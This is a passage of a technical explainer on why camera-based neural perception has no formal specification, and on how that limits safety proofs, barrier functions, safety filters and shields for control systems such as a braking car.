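# Why learned perception has no formal specification, and what this does to safety guarantees for control systems

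## What does a closed-loop safety guarantee prove, and what does it assume about the camera?

A closed-loop safety guarantee is a mathematical proof that a machine under automatic control never enters a dangerous state. The "closed loop" is a cycle that repeats many times a second. Sensors measure the surroundings, software estimates where things are from the measurements, a controller picks an action, and the action changes what the sensors measure next. The proof covers the whole cycle. Control engineers and computer scientists have good methods for such proofs when the controller receives the physical quantities it needs (position, speed, distance) either exactly or with an error of limited size.

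Many machines now get quantities such as distance from a neural network that reads camera images. A specification states precisely which outputs are correct for which inputs. The step from image to distance has no specification, because nobody has defined mathematically which images show a pedestrian. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) describes how this affects a vision-based cruise control. Apart from the network, the cruise control is a classical control system, and all the standard methods of analysis would apply if a perfect estimator, or one with reasonable error bounds, replaced the network.

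### The loop, and a car that has to brake

Miao and colleagues write the loop in a notation that will serve throughout. The state $x$ collects the true physical quantities that matter, and the environment $e$ collects conditions such as light and weather. The perception module $h$ turns a state and an environment into an estimate, the controller $g$ turns the estimate into an action, and the dynamics $f$ give the next state:

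$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t,\; g(h(x_t, e)))$$

The function $h$ represents both the camera and the network that processes its images. Writing it as a function of $x$ and $e$ is partly a notational convenience, since this works only if $e$ contains everything besides the state that alters the image, even the colour of a coat or the dirt on a lens. Miao and colleagues concede that identifying all these factors is hard, and they leave it to domain experts to name the dominant ones. The system counts as safe for a given set of starting states and environments if no run that begins there ever reaches an unsafe state.

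The running example is a car driving straight towards a pedestrian in its lane. Its state consists of the distance $d$ to the pedestrian and the speed $v$. The car gets the speed from wheel sensors and the distance from the camera. The safety property is that $d$ stays above zero. *Relational Analysis of Sensor Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) uses almost the same model, with the same safety property to prove. In that model, the distance shrinks at the rate $v$, the speed changes with the acceleration, and the controller either accelerates or brakes at a fixed rate. In our example, the car travels at 15 metres per second (54 km/h), its brakes slow it by $b = 6$ metres per second every second, and one cycle of the loop lasts $\tau = 0.1$ seconds.

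### Why an invariant gives safety for all time

The obvious way to prove that $d$ stays positive would be to show that if it is positive now, it is positive one cycle later. That is false. A car one metre from the pedestrian at 15 metres per second satisfies the property and is about to violate it whatever the controller does. The proof needs a stricter condition, one that leaves room to stop. From speed $v$ the car needs $v^2/2b$ metres to come to rest, which is 18.75 metres here, so the condition to try is

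$$d > \frac{v^2}{2b}.$$

The states that meet this condition form an invariant, a set of safe states that the system never leaves once inside. *Chemical Case Studies in KeYmaera X* (Bohrer, 2022) gives the proof rule, which has three premises. Every starting state must lie in the set, one pass through the loop from any state in the set must end in the set, and every state in the set must be safe. It follows by induction that the car is in a safe state after every pass through the loop, however long it drives.

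For the car, only the middle premise takes any work. Suppose the controller follows a simple rule: hold the speed if $d - v^2/2b$ is larger than $v\tau$, and otherwise brake fully. Holding the speed for one cycle costs $v\tau$ metres, here 1.5, and leaves the braking distance as it was, so the car ends the cycle with some margin left. Under full braking the car covers $v\tau - b\tau^2/2$ metres, and its new braking distance is

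$$\frac{(v-b\tau)^2}{2b} = \frac{v^2}{2b} - v\tau + \frac{b\tau^2}{2},$$

which is shorter by exactly the distance just covered. The margin does not change at all. (A car that comes to rest partway through the cycle covers exactly its braking distance, and the margin is again the same.) Both branches of the rule therefore keep the car inside the set, and since the distance only shrinks during a cycle, a positive value at the end means a positive value throughout. With these numbers the car may hold its speed until the pedestrian is 20.25 metres away.

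Proofs about real controllers have the same structure with many more variables, and people usually check them by machine. *KeYmaera X*, the tool in Bohrer's title, is a proof assistant for systems that mix software decisions with continuous motion. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) uses it on a controller from Autoware, an open-source software stack for self-driving vehicles, and shows that the vehicle's motion preserves each clause of the invariant. In the braking case of a proof in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025), the invariant is that position plus braking distance stays within a limit, which is the condition above in different notation. Finding the invariant takes human insight, and *Collaborative Verification-Driven Engineering of Hybrid Systems* (2014), which proves that a robot keeps a safe distance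 from obstacles, calls it the most important manual step.

The safe distance in that 2014 proof depends on speed, braking power, worst-case acceleration, the delay in sensing and computing, and the speed of obstacles. One can read it as the minimum range that the obstacle sensors have to cover. On this reading, the braking car's camera must detect the pedestrian at 20.25 metres or more. The proof therefore gives a distance requirement for perception, but it doesn't specify what the network should output for any particular image.

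The middle step of the proof contains the assumption about the camera. The controller's rule compares $d$ with $v^2/2b$, and the calculation takes $d$ to be the true distance. The induction therefore establishes that $f(x, g(x))$ stays in the set, an expression that leaves out both the perception module and the environment. Miao and colleagues explicitly assume a perfect observer $h^*$, which returns the correct values for every state, and a controller that preserves the invariant when it runs on those values. A guarantee for the real car requires the same result for $f(x, g(h(x,e)))$ in every environment where the car is supposed to drive.

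A single bad reading is enough to break the induction. Suppose the pedestrian is 19 metres away and the network reports 25. The true margin is 0.25 metres, but the controller computes 6.25 and holds its speed. A tenth of a second later the pedestrian is 17.5 metres away and the car needs 18.75 to stop. Even if every later reading is correct and the car brakes at full force from then on, it reaches the pedestrian at almost 4 metres per second. If the network misses the pedestrian altogether, the controller has no $d$ to check and never applies the rule.

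### Barrier functions, safety filters and shields

Most current work expresses the invariant in a form that can supervise another controller, often a learned one that nobody has proved safe. A barrier function is a single number computed from the state that is zero or positive inside the invariant and negative outside it. For the car, $B(x) = d - v^2/2b$ works. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives the condition that makes such a function useful: from every state in the set, some available action must keep $B$ from falling faster than a limit that shrinks to zero as $B$ does. At the edge of the set, where $B$ is zero, that action must keep $B$ from falling at all. An engineer can check this condition state by state, without reasoning about every possible future trajectory.

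A safety filter enforces the condition while the machine runs. It predicts how the main controller's proposed action would change $B$, allows the action if the condition holds, and otherwise substitutes another. Filters built on barrier functions typically solve a small optimisation problem in each cycle to find the permitted action closest to the proposed one. Simpler designs switch to a fixed fallback, such as full braking, when the state reaches the edge of the set.

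Both kinds evaluate $B$ at the current state $x$, as if the filter had direct access to it. *Perception-Limited Smooth Safety Filtering* (2025) says that the classical versions "implicitly assume full perception of the environment". Robust versions tighten the condition to allow for an error in the state estimate. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) points out that their guarantee depends on someone having specified the size of that error properly.

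Even with an exact state, a safety filter can fail if its invariant is poor. Wang and colleagues ran several filters on a simulated car on a race track. The filter built on the largest possible safe set, computed numerically, finished all 100 runs without a collision, while one built on a barrier function that accounted only for the edges of the track finished 68.

Shields come from computer science and do a similar job for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) computes the shield before learning starts, from a safety rule and a coarse model of the environment. It sets up a game between the system and the environment, in which the environment can make any move the model allows, and finds the states from which the system can always avoid breaking the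 rule. The shield then either gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from or replaces an unsafe action after the learner has chosen it.

The worked example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. The inflow can reach 2 litres a second, and the valve, once open, must stay open for three seconds. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. The car likewise has to brake well before it reaches the pedestrian. The shield reads a label that a function computes from the true state, which here is the water level, and a float gauge can measure that. For the car, the label would be something like "pedestrian within 20 metres", and it would come from the network.

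The game also counts as won whenever the environment does something that the coarse model rules out. Alshiekh and colleagues include this clause because the shield only has to work in environments that conform to the model. The convention is reasonable, but it means the proof gives no guarantee once the model is wrong.

Some methods account for uncertainty about the state. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) builds shields that track every state the system might be in, given what it has observed, and permit only actions that are safe in all of them. Computing that set requires a model of which observations each state can produce, and that model is missing for a camera. In *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, Hunt, Fulton and colleagues (2020) enforced formal constraints on learners with visual input by combining object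 detection with automated reasoning about motion. The constraints depend on what the detector finds. They reported no unsafe behaviour on any of their benchmark problems.

Tabbara, Yang and colleagues (2025) note in *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* that most existing vision-based filters assume a perception model that maps images to a few interpretable quantities. They study a filter that instead works directly on the internal features of a vision network. This filter needs no state estimate at run time, but its training still uses ground truth from a simulator, either the distance to the nearest obstacle or a collision flag. It also comes without a proof. Wang and colleagues state plainly that learned certificates carry no guarantee of their own and must be verified after training, because the network only approximates the function the theory requires.

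### From the model to the road

All of these proofs are about models. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, give the cleanest account of what it takes to carry one over to a machine. They separate an abstract guarantee $\hat{G}$, which holds of a model and the data behind it, from an operational guarantee $G$, which holds of a physical system in its surroundings. An assumption $A$ connects the two:

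$$(\text{model satisfies } \hat{G}) \;\wedge\; (A \text{ is true}) \;\Rightarrow\; (\text{deployed system satisfies } G)$$

For the braking car, $\hat{G}$ is the result of the induction. The assumption $A$ is that the brakes deliver 6 metres per second squared on this road surface, a cycle takes no more than a tenth of a second, the pedestrian stands still, and the perception module reports the true distance. If any of these is false, the theorem is still correct but no longer applies, so the proof doesn't establish that the car is safe, although it may be.

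Li and colleagues require that an assumption be something that evidence could refute. The assumption about the camera meets this requirement, because a single image with a missed pedestrian would refute it. Confirming it is harder than checking the brakes against a measured number, because the assumption covers every image the camera could take in the conditions where the car is meant to drive.

Li and colleagues conclude that papers often leave assumptions about sensing and perception underspecified or unstated. They reviewed 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 on control, verification and run-time safety, and extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees. They labelled each assumption by subject, allowing more than one label, which gave 637 labels in all. Modelling assumptions, such as that the dynamics have a certain mathematical form, accounted for 53.8% of the labels. Sensing and perception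 together accounted for 8.5%, or about 54 labels. Safety was the most common kind of guarantee, yet perception assumptions made up a smaller share of the support for safety guarantees than for guarantees about performance or about whether a workable plan exists. Explicit assumptions about neural networks were also rare.

Many control papers involve no camera, so a low percentage partly reflects the papers' topics. Li and colleagues warn that their broadest label, for the choice of mathematical abstraction, may include assumptions that belonged under sensing or perception, and that page limits may explain some omissions. Their sample also favours modelling and verification over perception and field deployment. The survey cannot show how engineers document the systems they ship, but it is decent evidence about the research literature, where "the state is $x$" tends to be treated as just a choice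 of notation, although it is also a claim about a sensor.

Li and colleagues ask researchers to state the conditions on their inputs, such as limits on noise and delay or a minimum detection rate for the objects that matter to safety. They single out a 2021 paper by Yang and Ozay that already does so. Its safety proof holds as long as at most $k$ of any $m$ consecutive measurements are missing. A controller can count missing measurements while it drives, but it cannot detect a wrong distance from the camera using that number alone.

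## Why is there no mathematical specification of a pedestrian or a runway in an image?

A sorting routine takes a list of numbers $a$ and returns a list $s$. Its specification fits on one line:

$$s \text{ is a rearrangement of } a \;\;\wedge\;\; s_1 \le s_2 \le \dots \le s_n.$$

The line does not specify how to sort. Many algorithms satisfy it, and a proof can show that a given algorithm does so for every possible list.

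A specification for the braking car's network would have to begin with something like "if this array of pixels shows a pedestrian 19 metres ahead". *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) gives the standard form. A specification is a pair of conditions, $\Phi$ on the input and $\Psi$ on the output, and a verifier has to establish for a network $N$ that

$$\text{for every image } p:\quad \Phi(p) \Rightarrow \Psi(N(p)).$$

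Here $N$ is the network alone, whereas $h$ in the previous section also included the camera. For the car, $\Psi$ is easy to write, for example as "the reported distance lies between 18.5 and 19.5 metres". $\Phi$ would be a formula in the pixel values that is true of exactly those arrays that show a pedestrian at 19 metres, and nobody has written one.

### The argument, premise by premise

Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, a set of lecture notes, remarks that it is extremely hard to write down when a picture represents a dog, and that anyone who could do it would probably not need a neural network. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, make the same point about stop signs. A formula would have to capture the position, shape and orientation of every possible stop sign in terms of pixels, and with that formula a programmer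 could write the detector directly. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. Engineers train a network for a task because they know no explicit rule for it.
2. Nobody can characterise, in terms of pixels, the set of images that a given true state can produce.
3. Therefore there is no formula against which to verify the network.

Teams usually turn to deep learning because a problem is too complex to specify analytically, according to *Deep Learning & Software Engineering* (Devanbu, Dwyer and colleagues, 2020), the report of a workshop sponsored by the US National Science Foundation. But some learned components do have specifications. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes ACAS Xu, the oldest benchmark in neural network verification. Its network advises an aircraft on how to avoid another, using five measurements of distance,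 angle and speed. The engineers who designed the collision avoidance software wrote nine properties for the network. One is that it must not advise "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. In the verifier's format, this property becomes a range for each of the five inputs and a constraint on the output. So a learned component can have a specification when its inputs are physical quantities, but writing one becomes difficult when the inputs are pixels.

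The lack of a rule also doesn't imply the lack of a specification, because a specification need not contain an algorithm, as the sorting example shows. If $\Phi$ were a formula that a computer could evaluate on the pixels, then evaluating it would detect the pedestrian, and Xie and colleagues would be right that nobody needs the network (unless the formula took too long to evaluate ten times a second). But $\Phi$ could also have the form "there is a scene with a pedestrian 19 metres ahead which the camera would turn into this image". That defines a set of images without providing any way to find the pedestrian in one, so engineers would still want a network. Such a specification requires a mathematical description of the camera and of every scene the car could meet.

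The argument therefore rests on the premise about the images of a state. Write $c(x,e)$ for the image that the camera records in state $x$ and environment $e$, and $E$ for all the environments in which the car is meant to drive. The images belonging to $x$ are then

$$I(x) = \{\, c(x,e) : e \in E \,\}.$$

Neither $c$ nor $E$ has a definition, so this only looks like one. Cordeiro and colleagues make a similar point about what they call the data manifold, the small part of possible pixel arrays that a network will receive in operation. A specification should cover the inputs on the manifold and no others, but in most cases the manifold has no precise mathematical definition.

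The sets $I(x)$ can also overlap. On a road of unknown slope, an adult 1.8 metres tall at a distance of 21 metres and a child 1.2 metres tall at 14 metres can have outlines of the same size and position in the image. The braking car may hold its speed at 21 metres but can no longer stop in time at 14. Clothes and proportions will usually distinguish the child from the adult, but there is no guarantee that every image has exactly one correct distance, and a specification would have to define what the network should report when there are several.

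Serrano, Sylla and Warren (2020), in *Generate and Verify Semantically Meaningful Formal Analysis of Neural Network Perception Systems*, call it "impossible" to specify formally that a classifier recognises pedestrians correctly. *VERIFAI* (2019), which presents a toolkit for analysing systems with learned parts, more cautiously calls it "extremely difficult, if not impossible". These are judgments from experience, and nobody has proved that no such specification exists. The argument doesn't need that proof, because a verifier needs an actual specification to check against and none is available.

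Correct perception has no formal specification, but some other properties of the network do. Bollig points out that robustness and fairness can be written as formulas. Lecture slides by Seshia add monotonicity and invariance under geometric transformations, such as rotating the image. A verifier can check all of these properties, but none of them guarantees that the network detects a pedestrian correctly.

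### What unlimited computing power would change

Neural network verification has a second, better-known difficulty, which is size. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2019) lists specification and scalability as separate problems. The networks it considers take images of up to millions of pixels and have many layers, which makes them too large for existing tools to analyse. To keep verification tractable, Xie and colleagues shrank their traffic-sign images to 16 by 16 pixels, and the sign classifiers for their most basic property had three hidden layers of 12 neurons each. Better algorithms and faster computers can reduce this difficulty.

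Better verifiers would not supply the missing $\Phi$. Even with a verifier that instantly settled any question about any network, an engineer would still have to enter a property. She could leave out the input condition and let the verifier search all pixel arrays for one on which the network misbehaves. Cheng and colleagues report that such a search always finds counterexamples, but experts reject them because the images have no texture or are otherwise too far from anything a camera would record. An unlimited verifier would produce the same useless images faster. The experts are applying an input condition that they can't write down.

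### Local robustness

The property that researchers most often prove about image networks gets round the missing input condition by starting from one particular image $p_0$. A network is locally robust at $p_0$ if its output stays the same for all images within a small distance $\varepsilon$:

$$\text{for every image } p:\quad \|p - p_0\| \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; N(p) = N(p_0).$$

The distance between two images is often measured as the largest change in any single pixel. For networks that output a number, such as a distance, Cordeiro and colleagues give a version in which the output may change by at most a small $\delta$. Even very accurate networks can change their answer when someone alters the pixels by amounts too small to see, and a proof of local robustness rules this out for images near $p_0$.

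However, the formula contains nothing about pedestrians. A network that answers "no pedestrian" to every image satisfies it at every $p_0$ and for every $\varepsilon$. More realistically, a network might answer "no pedestrian" by a wide margin on a night-time photograph of someone in a dark coat. The network may well be robust around that photograph, in which case the proof establishes that it misses the pedestrian in all the neighbouring images too.

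A person can repair this by labelling $p_0$ and requiring the correct label throughout the neighbourhood. Cordeiro and colleagues say the usual practice is to do this around every image in the training set, so that the union of the small regions stands in for the undefined manifold. Each proof then establishes correctness for infinitely many images, but they are nearly identical. An example specification in the same paper uses a radius of 0.01, with pixel values from 0 to 1. If the pedestrian takes one step sideways, some pixels at the edge of the coat change from dark cloth (0.1, say) to a bright wall (0.8), which is seventy times the radius. A photograph taken after that step therefore lies outside the region, and the proof doesn't apply to it.

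A larger radius does not help, because distance between pixel arrays is a poor measure of whether two images show the same thing. In *Formal Verification of CNN-based Perception Systems*, Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2018) compared two altered versions of a handwritten digit. A brightened version, which anyone would read as the same digit, was at a distance of 17.16 from the original, while a version with random noise, whose correct label is less clear, was at 16.02. Any radius large enough to include the brightened version therefore also includes the noisy one. Kouvaros and Lomuscio replaced the distance with a list of transformations and verified that a network's answer stays the same under shifting, rescaling and changes of brightness and contrast. These transformations are closer to the changes a car's camera encounters, but each proof still begins with one image, and no combination of shifts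 and brightness changes turns an image of a standing man into one of a woman on crutches. Serrano and colleagues conclude more generally that local robustness gives no information about which other images the network will handle correctly.

### Runways and pedestrians

How much of the specification is missing depends on the object. A runway is close to the best case because it is a flat, stationary rectangle with standard markings, and surveyors have measured its corners. The aircraft's pose (its position and orientation relative to the runway) has a true numerical value that satellite navigation or ground instruments can measure without the camera, which settles $\Psi$. Part of $\Phi$ also follows from geometry, since for any pose one can calculate the pixel coordinates where each corner of the runway should appear.

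Serrano and colleagues studied a similar road problem, in which a network estimates the distance from the car to a lane marker. They could directly specify that the estimate must lie within 0.25 metres of the true distance $d$, for every $d$ and every angle of the car within a stated range. To complete the formula, they needed a function from distance and angle to images, so they used a trained network in place of the camera.

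Geometry gives the position of the runway in the picture but not its appearance, which depends on rain, snow, low sun, worn paint and tyre marks. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) reports that TaxiNet, a network that estimates a taxiing aircraft's heading from camera images, was right on 91.25% of a set of bright images and 53.87% of a set of dark ones. The true heading is just as well defined in the dark. The two sets differ in $e$, here the lighting, which no survey of the airport covers.

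$\Psi$ is also in doubt for pedestrians, because the distance to a pedestrian has a true value only once someone has decided what counts as a pedestrian. A person in a wheelchair presumably counts, as do a child in a dinosaur costume, a worker halfway out of a manhole, and someone whose feet are all that is visible under a parked van. A mannequin or a life-size photograph of a footballer on the side of a bus does not. The list can be extended indefinitely, and people will keep inventing clothes and vehicles that are not on it. Pedestrians also have no fixed shape from which to calculate where the outline should fall in the image. In practice, human annotators supply the labels, and if two of them disagree about a dark patch beside a hedge, there may be no measurement to settle it.

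A perfect model of cameras and weather would therefore complete the specification for runways, but not for pedestrians, because it would not determine which scenes contain a pedestrian.

### Networks in place of formulas

If people can recognise a property but not define it, a network trained on their labels can stand in for the missing formula. Cheng and colleagues tried this on a network developed by Audi, which reads a camera image and outputs the car's next waypoint and its orientation there. One property they wanted was that the network's output never steers the car to the far left when the road bends to the right. "Steering to the far left" is an inequality on the outputs, but "the road bends to the right" has no such formula, so they trained a small additional network, the characteriser, to recognise it from labelled images. The characteriser takes as input the values of neurons in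 one of the main network's last layers, rather than pixels.

The verifier then searches for neuron values in that layer for which the characteriser outputs "yes" and the main network's output is dangerous. If there are none, the property holds for every image that the characteriser accepts. The search skips all the earlier layers, which also eases the problem of size. To exclude neuron values that no real image would produce, Cheng and colleagues restricted the search to the range observed on the training data, and they require a monitor that raises a warning if the network ever leaves that range on the road. This way they proved the property about the far left. They could not prove that the network never outputs a straight course when the road bends right, and they suspect that the network itself is at fault.

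The proof carries over to real roads that bend right only if the characteriser is correct on every image, an assumption Cheng and colleagues call perfect generalisation. For characterisers that make mistakes, they define $\gamma$ as the probability that an image has the property but the characteriser rejects it. The proof leaves these images out, so the guarantee holds with probability $1-\gamma$. This probability can be high even when the characteriser misses many of the images that have the property, because $\gamma$ is a share of all images. Suppose one image in a hundred shows a pedestrian and a characteriser for pedestrians misses half of these images. Then $\gamma$ is 0.5% and the guarantee holds with probability 99.5%, although the proof leaves out half of the images that show a pedestrian.

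For some properties, such as the presence of traffic in adjacent lanes, Cheng and colleagues found it very difficult to train a characteriser, and the result was hardly better than chance. They attribute this to the network's late layers discarding information that its output does not need. If the early layers lose the information about a pedestrian in a dark coat, the late neurons may have the same values as for an empty road. The characteriser reads only those neurons, so it will probably also classify the image as having no pedestrian. The proof is then most likely to exclude the images in which the main network misses a pedestrian.

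Xie and colleagues avoid this dependence by giving the second network its own view of the image. They call it a specification network. If $f$ is the network that drives the car and $g$ is a separate network that has learned to detect stop signs, the property becomes

$$\text{for every image } p:\quad g(p) = \text{yes} \;\Rightarrow\; f(p) = \text{decelerate}.$$

This is a complete formula, and existing verification tools can check it with modest changes. Xie and colleagues tested a simplified version, in which $f$ must assign an image to a class whenever $g$ detects that class, on German traffic signs and handwritten digits. All the traffic-sign classifiers satisfied the property, and they attributed this to the images' low resolution. The digit classifiers all violated it, except in one case where the verifier ran out of time. A specification network can also stand in for the data manifold.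 Xie and colleagues trained one to reconstruct ordinary digits and required another property to hold only for images that it reconstructed well. The counterexamples then looked like digits, whereas without this condition they were often random noise.

A successful proof shows that $f$ agrees with $g$, but not that $g$ detects stop signs. Proving that would require the formula that $g$ replaces. If $g$ never output "yes", every $f$ would pass. When a violation is found, either network could be wrong, and a person has to look at the image to decide which. Xie and colleagues advise training $g$ on different data from $f$, preferably with a different architecture, to avoid systematic errors. This makes shared mistakes less likely but doesn't rule them out. They also suggest that regulators or certification bodies such as Germany's TÜV could issue reference networks. This would give manufacturers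 a common standard, but proofs based on a reference network would not cover any stop sign that the network misses.

### Specifying the whole system instead

In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017) accept that a specification for a module that distinguishes humans from other objects is hard, perhaps impossible, to write, but argue that engineers may not need one and should instead specify the behaviour of the whole system. Their example is the requirement that a vehicle keep a minimum distance from any object while it is moving. This property, like the condition $d > 0$ for the braking car, does not refer to any learned component. *VERIFAI* applies the idea by placing the perception component in a simulated closed loop and checking a system-level property.

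A system-level property that refers to "any object" covers wheelchairs and dinosaur costumes, so nobody has to define a pedestrian. It also separates errors that matter from errors that don't. If a pedestrian is 60 metres away and the network reports 50, the car holds its speed, as it would have with the correct distance. In the earlier example, the network reported 25 metres for a pedestrian at 19, and the error led to a collision.

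But proving the property still requires a description of the camera, because the perception module $h(x,e)$ is $N(c(x,e))$, and the camera term $c$ is undefined. The proposal changes what engineers have to prove without supplying the premise about perception that the proof needs. In *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024) discuss the rule "if you see a pedestrian, stop at least ten feet away". Following it involves perceiving the pedestrian in sensor signals, deciding what to do, and carrying out the action, and each part has its own kind of description. They write that verification may be feasible within any one part, but that getting from one to another is hard.

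The proposal also gives the people who build the detector no criterion for judging its output. They work with single images, while a system-level property describes what the car does over time. Whether a missed pedestrian in one frame causes a collision depends on the speed, the distance and the next few frames. Testers need an oracle, a way to decide whether a given output is right. Devanbu and colleagues describe defining one as a "prominent challenge" for some defects in deep learning. They add that industrial teams often have no formal requirements and aim for a threshold on some standard accuracy measure. Such a measure typically counts a pedestrian missed at 19 metres the same as one missed at 90.

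Seshia and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They grant that a formal specification of the component would be useful for testing, and suggest that a "likely specification" that software could infer from observed behaviour and other artefacts would be enough. If the observed behaviour is the network's own, however, the inferred specification will include the network's habitual mistakes. Devanbu and colleagues mention two other substitutes. Testers can check how the output changes when they vary the input, which is close to testing robustness and has the same limits. They can also compare the network with an older rule-based program for the same task, if a good enough one exists.

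A more promising approach is to start from the property the whole system must satisfy and derive what the controller needs from perception, as *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) does. The resulting requirement relates true states to estimates. A tester who knows the true distance can then check whether the estimate from a single image meets the requirement, but the requirement still doesn't describe the images themselves.

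## What can be proved if the perception error is assumed to stay below a bound?

The simplest way to carry a closed-loop proof over to a real camera is to assume that the network is never wrong by more than a stated amount. If $\hat d$ is the distance the network reports to the braking car and $\delta$ is the stated amount, the assumption is

$$|\hat d - d| \le \delta$$

in every state and environment the car will meet. The formula contains no pixels, so nobody has to define which images show a pedestrian. In return, someone has to find a number $\delta$ and give a reason to believe it.

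### Margins for the braking car

The car in the earlier proof reacted within one 0.1-second cycle. A more realistic delay is half a second from when the camera takes the image to when the brakes reach full force. At 15 metres per second, the car covers 7.5 metres in that time and another 18.75 metres while braking, so it needs 26.25 metres to stop.

Suppose the error never exceeds 3 metres. The controller then has to brake as soon as the estimate falls to 29.25 metres. While the estimate is above that, the true distance is above 26.25 metres and the car can still stop, so the induction works as before with $\hat d - 3$ in place of $d$. The car may now brake earlier than it has to. If the estimate is 3 metres too short, the car starts braking at a true distance of 32.25 metres, which is 6 metres earlier than necessary.

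Missed detections need separate treatment. Suppose the network can lose the pedestrian for up to one second, and the controller treats a frame without a detection as an empty road. The car travels 15 metres in that second, so it can safely hold its speed only while the estimated distance is above 44.25 metres. If the pedestrian stands still, a controller with memory can avoid most of this extra margin after its first reading by subtracting the distance driven since then. Memory does not help if the missed second comes before the first detection. If the network can detect pedestrians up to 40 metres away, the car can safely drive at about 69 km/h when detection is immediate, but only at about 53 km/h when it may come a second late.

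If the network never detects the pedestrian, no margin helps, and the car reaches them at 15 metres per second. An error bound covers only inaccurate measurements, so the proof needs a second assumption about how long a miss can last. Yang and Ozay's limit of $k$ missing measurements in any $m$ is one such assumption. This limit is harder to monitor for a detector than for a sensor that drops out, because the controller receives the same output for a missed pedestrian as for an empty road.

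The methods in the rest of this section mostly deal with inaccurate numerical estimates. In nearly all their test cases, the camera estimates the machine's own position, so there is always some estimate, even if it is a poor one.

### Errors that grow slowly away from the training data

A bound for all states is a lot to ask of a network that has seen only some of them. Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, start from a weaker assumption about the states near the training data. Let $\eta(x)$ be the perception error in state $x$, meaning the reported position minus the true one, and let $x_i$ be a state in which someone collected a training image. They assume that for every $x$ within a radius $r$ of $x_i$,

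$$\|\eta(x) - \eta(x_i)\| \le S\,\|x - x_i\|.$$

In words, the error changes by at most $S$ metres for each metre that the machine moves away from the training state. The error at $x_i$ is something engineers can measure, since they know the true position there. It follows that the error is at most $\gamma$ wherever

$$\|\eta(x_i)\| + S\,\|x - x_i\| \le \gamma$$

for some training state $x_i$ within the radius. These states together make up a safe region in which the controller can rely on the network.

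The machine must also stay in that region, and this creates a circle. The network is accurate only near the training data, and the controller keeps the machine near the training data only if the network is accurate. Dean and colleagues break the circle for machines with known linear dynamics. Their theorem uses three more numbers:

- $R_0$, the largest error on the training data
- $q$, how far the machine would stray from the training states if perception were perfect
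- $\Phi$, how far off course a perception error of at most one metre can push the machine, in the worst case

The machine then strays by at most $q + \Phi \times \text{error}$, while the error is at most $R_0 + S \times \text{distance strayed}$. Substituting the first inequality into the second gives

$$\text{error} \;\le\; \frac{S q + R_0}{1 - S\Phi}, \qquad \text{provided that} \qquad \Phi \le \frac{1 - q/r}{S + R_0/r}.$$

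(The formula printed in the paper lacks the factor $S$ in front of $q$, but the paper's two inequalities lead to the version here.) The condition on $\Phi$ keeps the machine within $r$, the distance up to which the slope assumption holds.

For a car following a marked route, with $R_0 = 0.1$ metres, $S = 0.2$, $r = 2$ metres, $q = 0.5$ metres and $\Phi = 2$, the condition allows $\Phi$ up to 3, so the theorem applies. The error never exceeds 0.33 metres and the car never strays more than 1.17 metres from the training data. If $S$ were 0.5, being a metre off the route would add half a metre of error, which could push the car another metre off, and the argument would give no bound. For one class of systems, Dean and colleagues construct an error with slope $S$ under which the machine returns to its target only if the design keeps $\Phi$ below $1/S$, so the restriction is not just a product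 of a cautious proof.

An engineer can compute $\Phi$ from the dynamics and the controller, and can read $R_0$ off the training data. The slope $S$ has to be estimated. The proposed method samples many extra states around each training state and takes the steepest slope it observes, $\hat S$. The true slope could be steeper between the samples, so the estimate needs a correction. If no state in the neighbourhood is farther than $s$ from a sample, then

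$$S \le \hat S\left(1 + \frac{s}{\ell}\right) + \frac{L s}{\ell}.$$

Here $L$ limits how fast the error can change between any two nearby states, and $\ell$ is a distance from the training state beyond which the steepest slope occurs. Both are further assumptions that sampling alone does not confirm. With $\hat S = 0.2$, $s = 0.1$ metres, $\ell = 1$ metre and $L = 1$, the corrected slope is 0.32. This lowers the largest permitted $\Phi$ from 3 to 2.03, and the car in the example only just passes. The number of samples needed also rises quickly with the number of state components. A spacing of 0.1 metres in a radius of 2 takes about 400 samples around each training state when the state has two components, and 160,000 when it has four.

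Dean and colleagues tested the method on synthetic images of a moving white circle and on dashboard images from CARLA, a driving simulator. In CARLA they used two perception modules, a small network trained on about 30,000 images and a program that matched each image against a map of the route. In 200 runs for each module, controllers designed with the condition on $\Phi$ kept the car near the training data. Standard controllers, which treated the module's output as an ordinary noisy signal, let the car drift away from the data until perception failed, and control then failed too.

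The theorem assumes that the image depends only on the state, so the environment must be fixed. Dean and colleagues expect many of the results to extend to disturbances with a limited effect on the output, such as random pixel noise, but a slope measured at noon is weak evidence of the slope on the same road at dusk. The slope condition also suits position estimates better than detections. If the car moves half a metre and a pedestrian's score falls just below the detector's threshold, the distance estimate disappears, and no finite $S$ can describe that change.

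### Barrier functions with room for error

Once an engineer has a bound, she can build it into a safety filter. The filters described earlier keep a barrier function $B$ from falling too fast. Suppose the rate at which $B$ changes under an action $u$ is $D(x) + G(x)u$, where $D$ is the part that happens regardless of the action and $G$ is the action's effect. With an exact state, the filter requires

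$$D(x) + G(x)\,u \;\ge\; -\alpha(B(x)),$$

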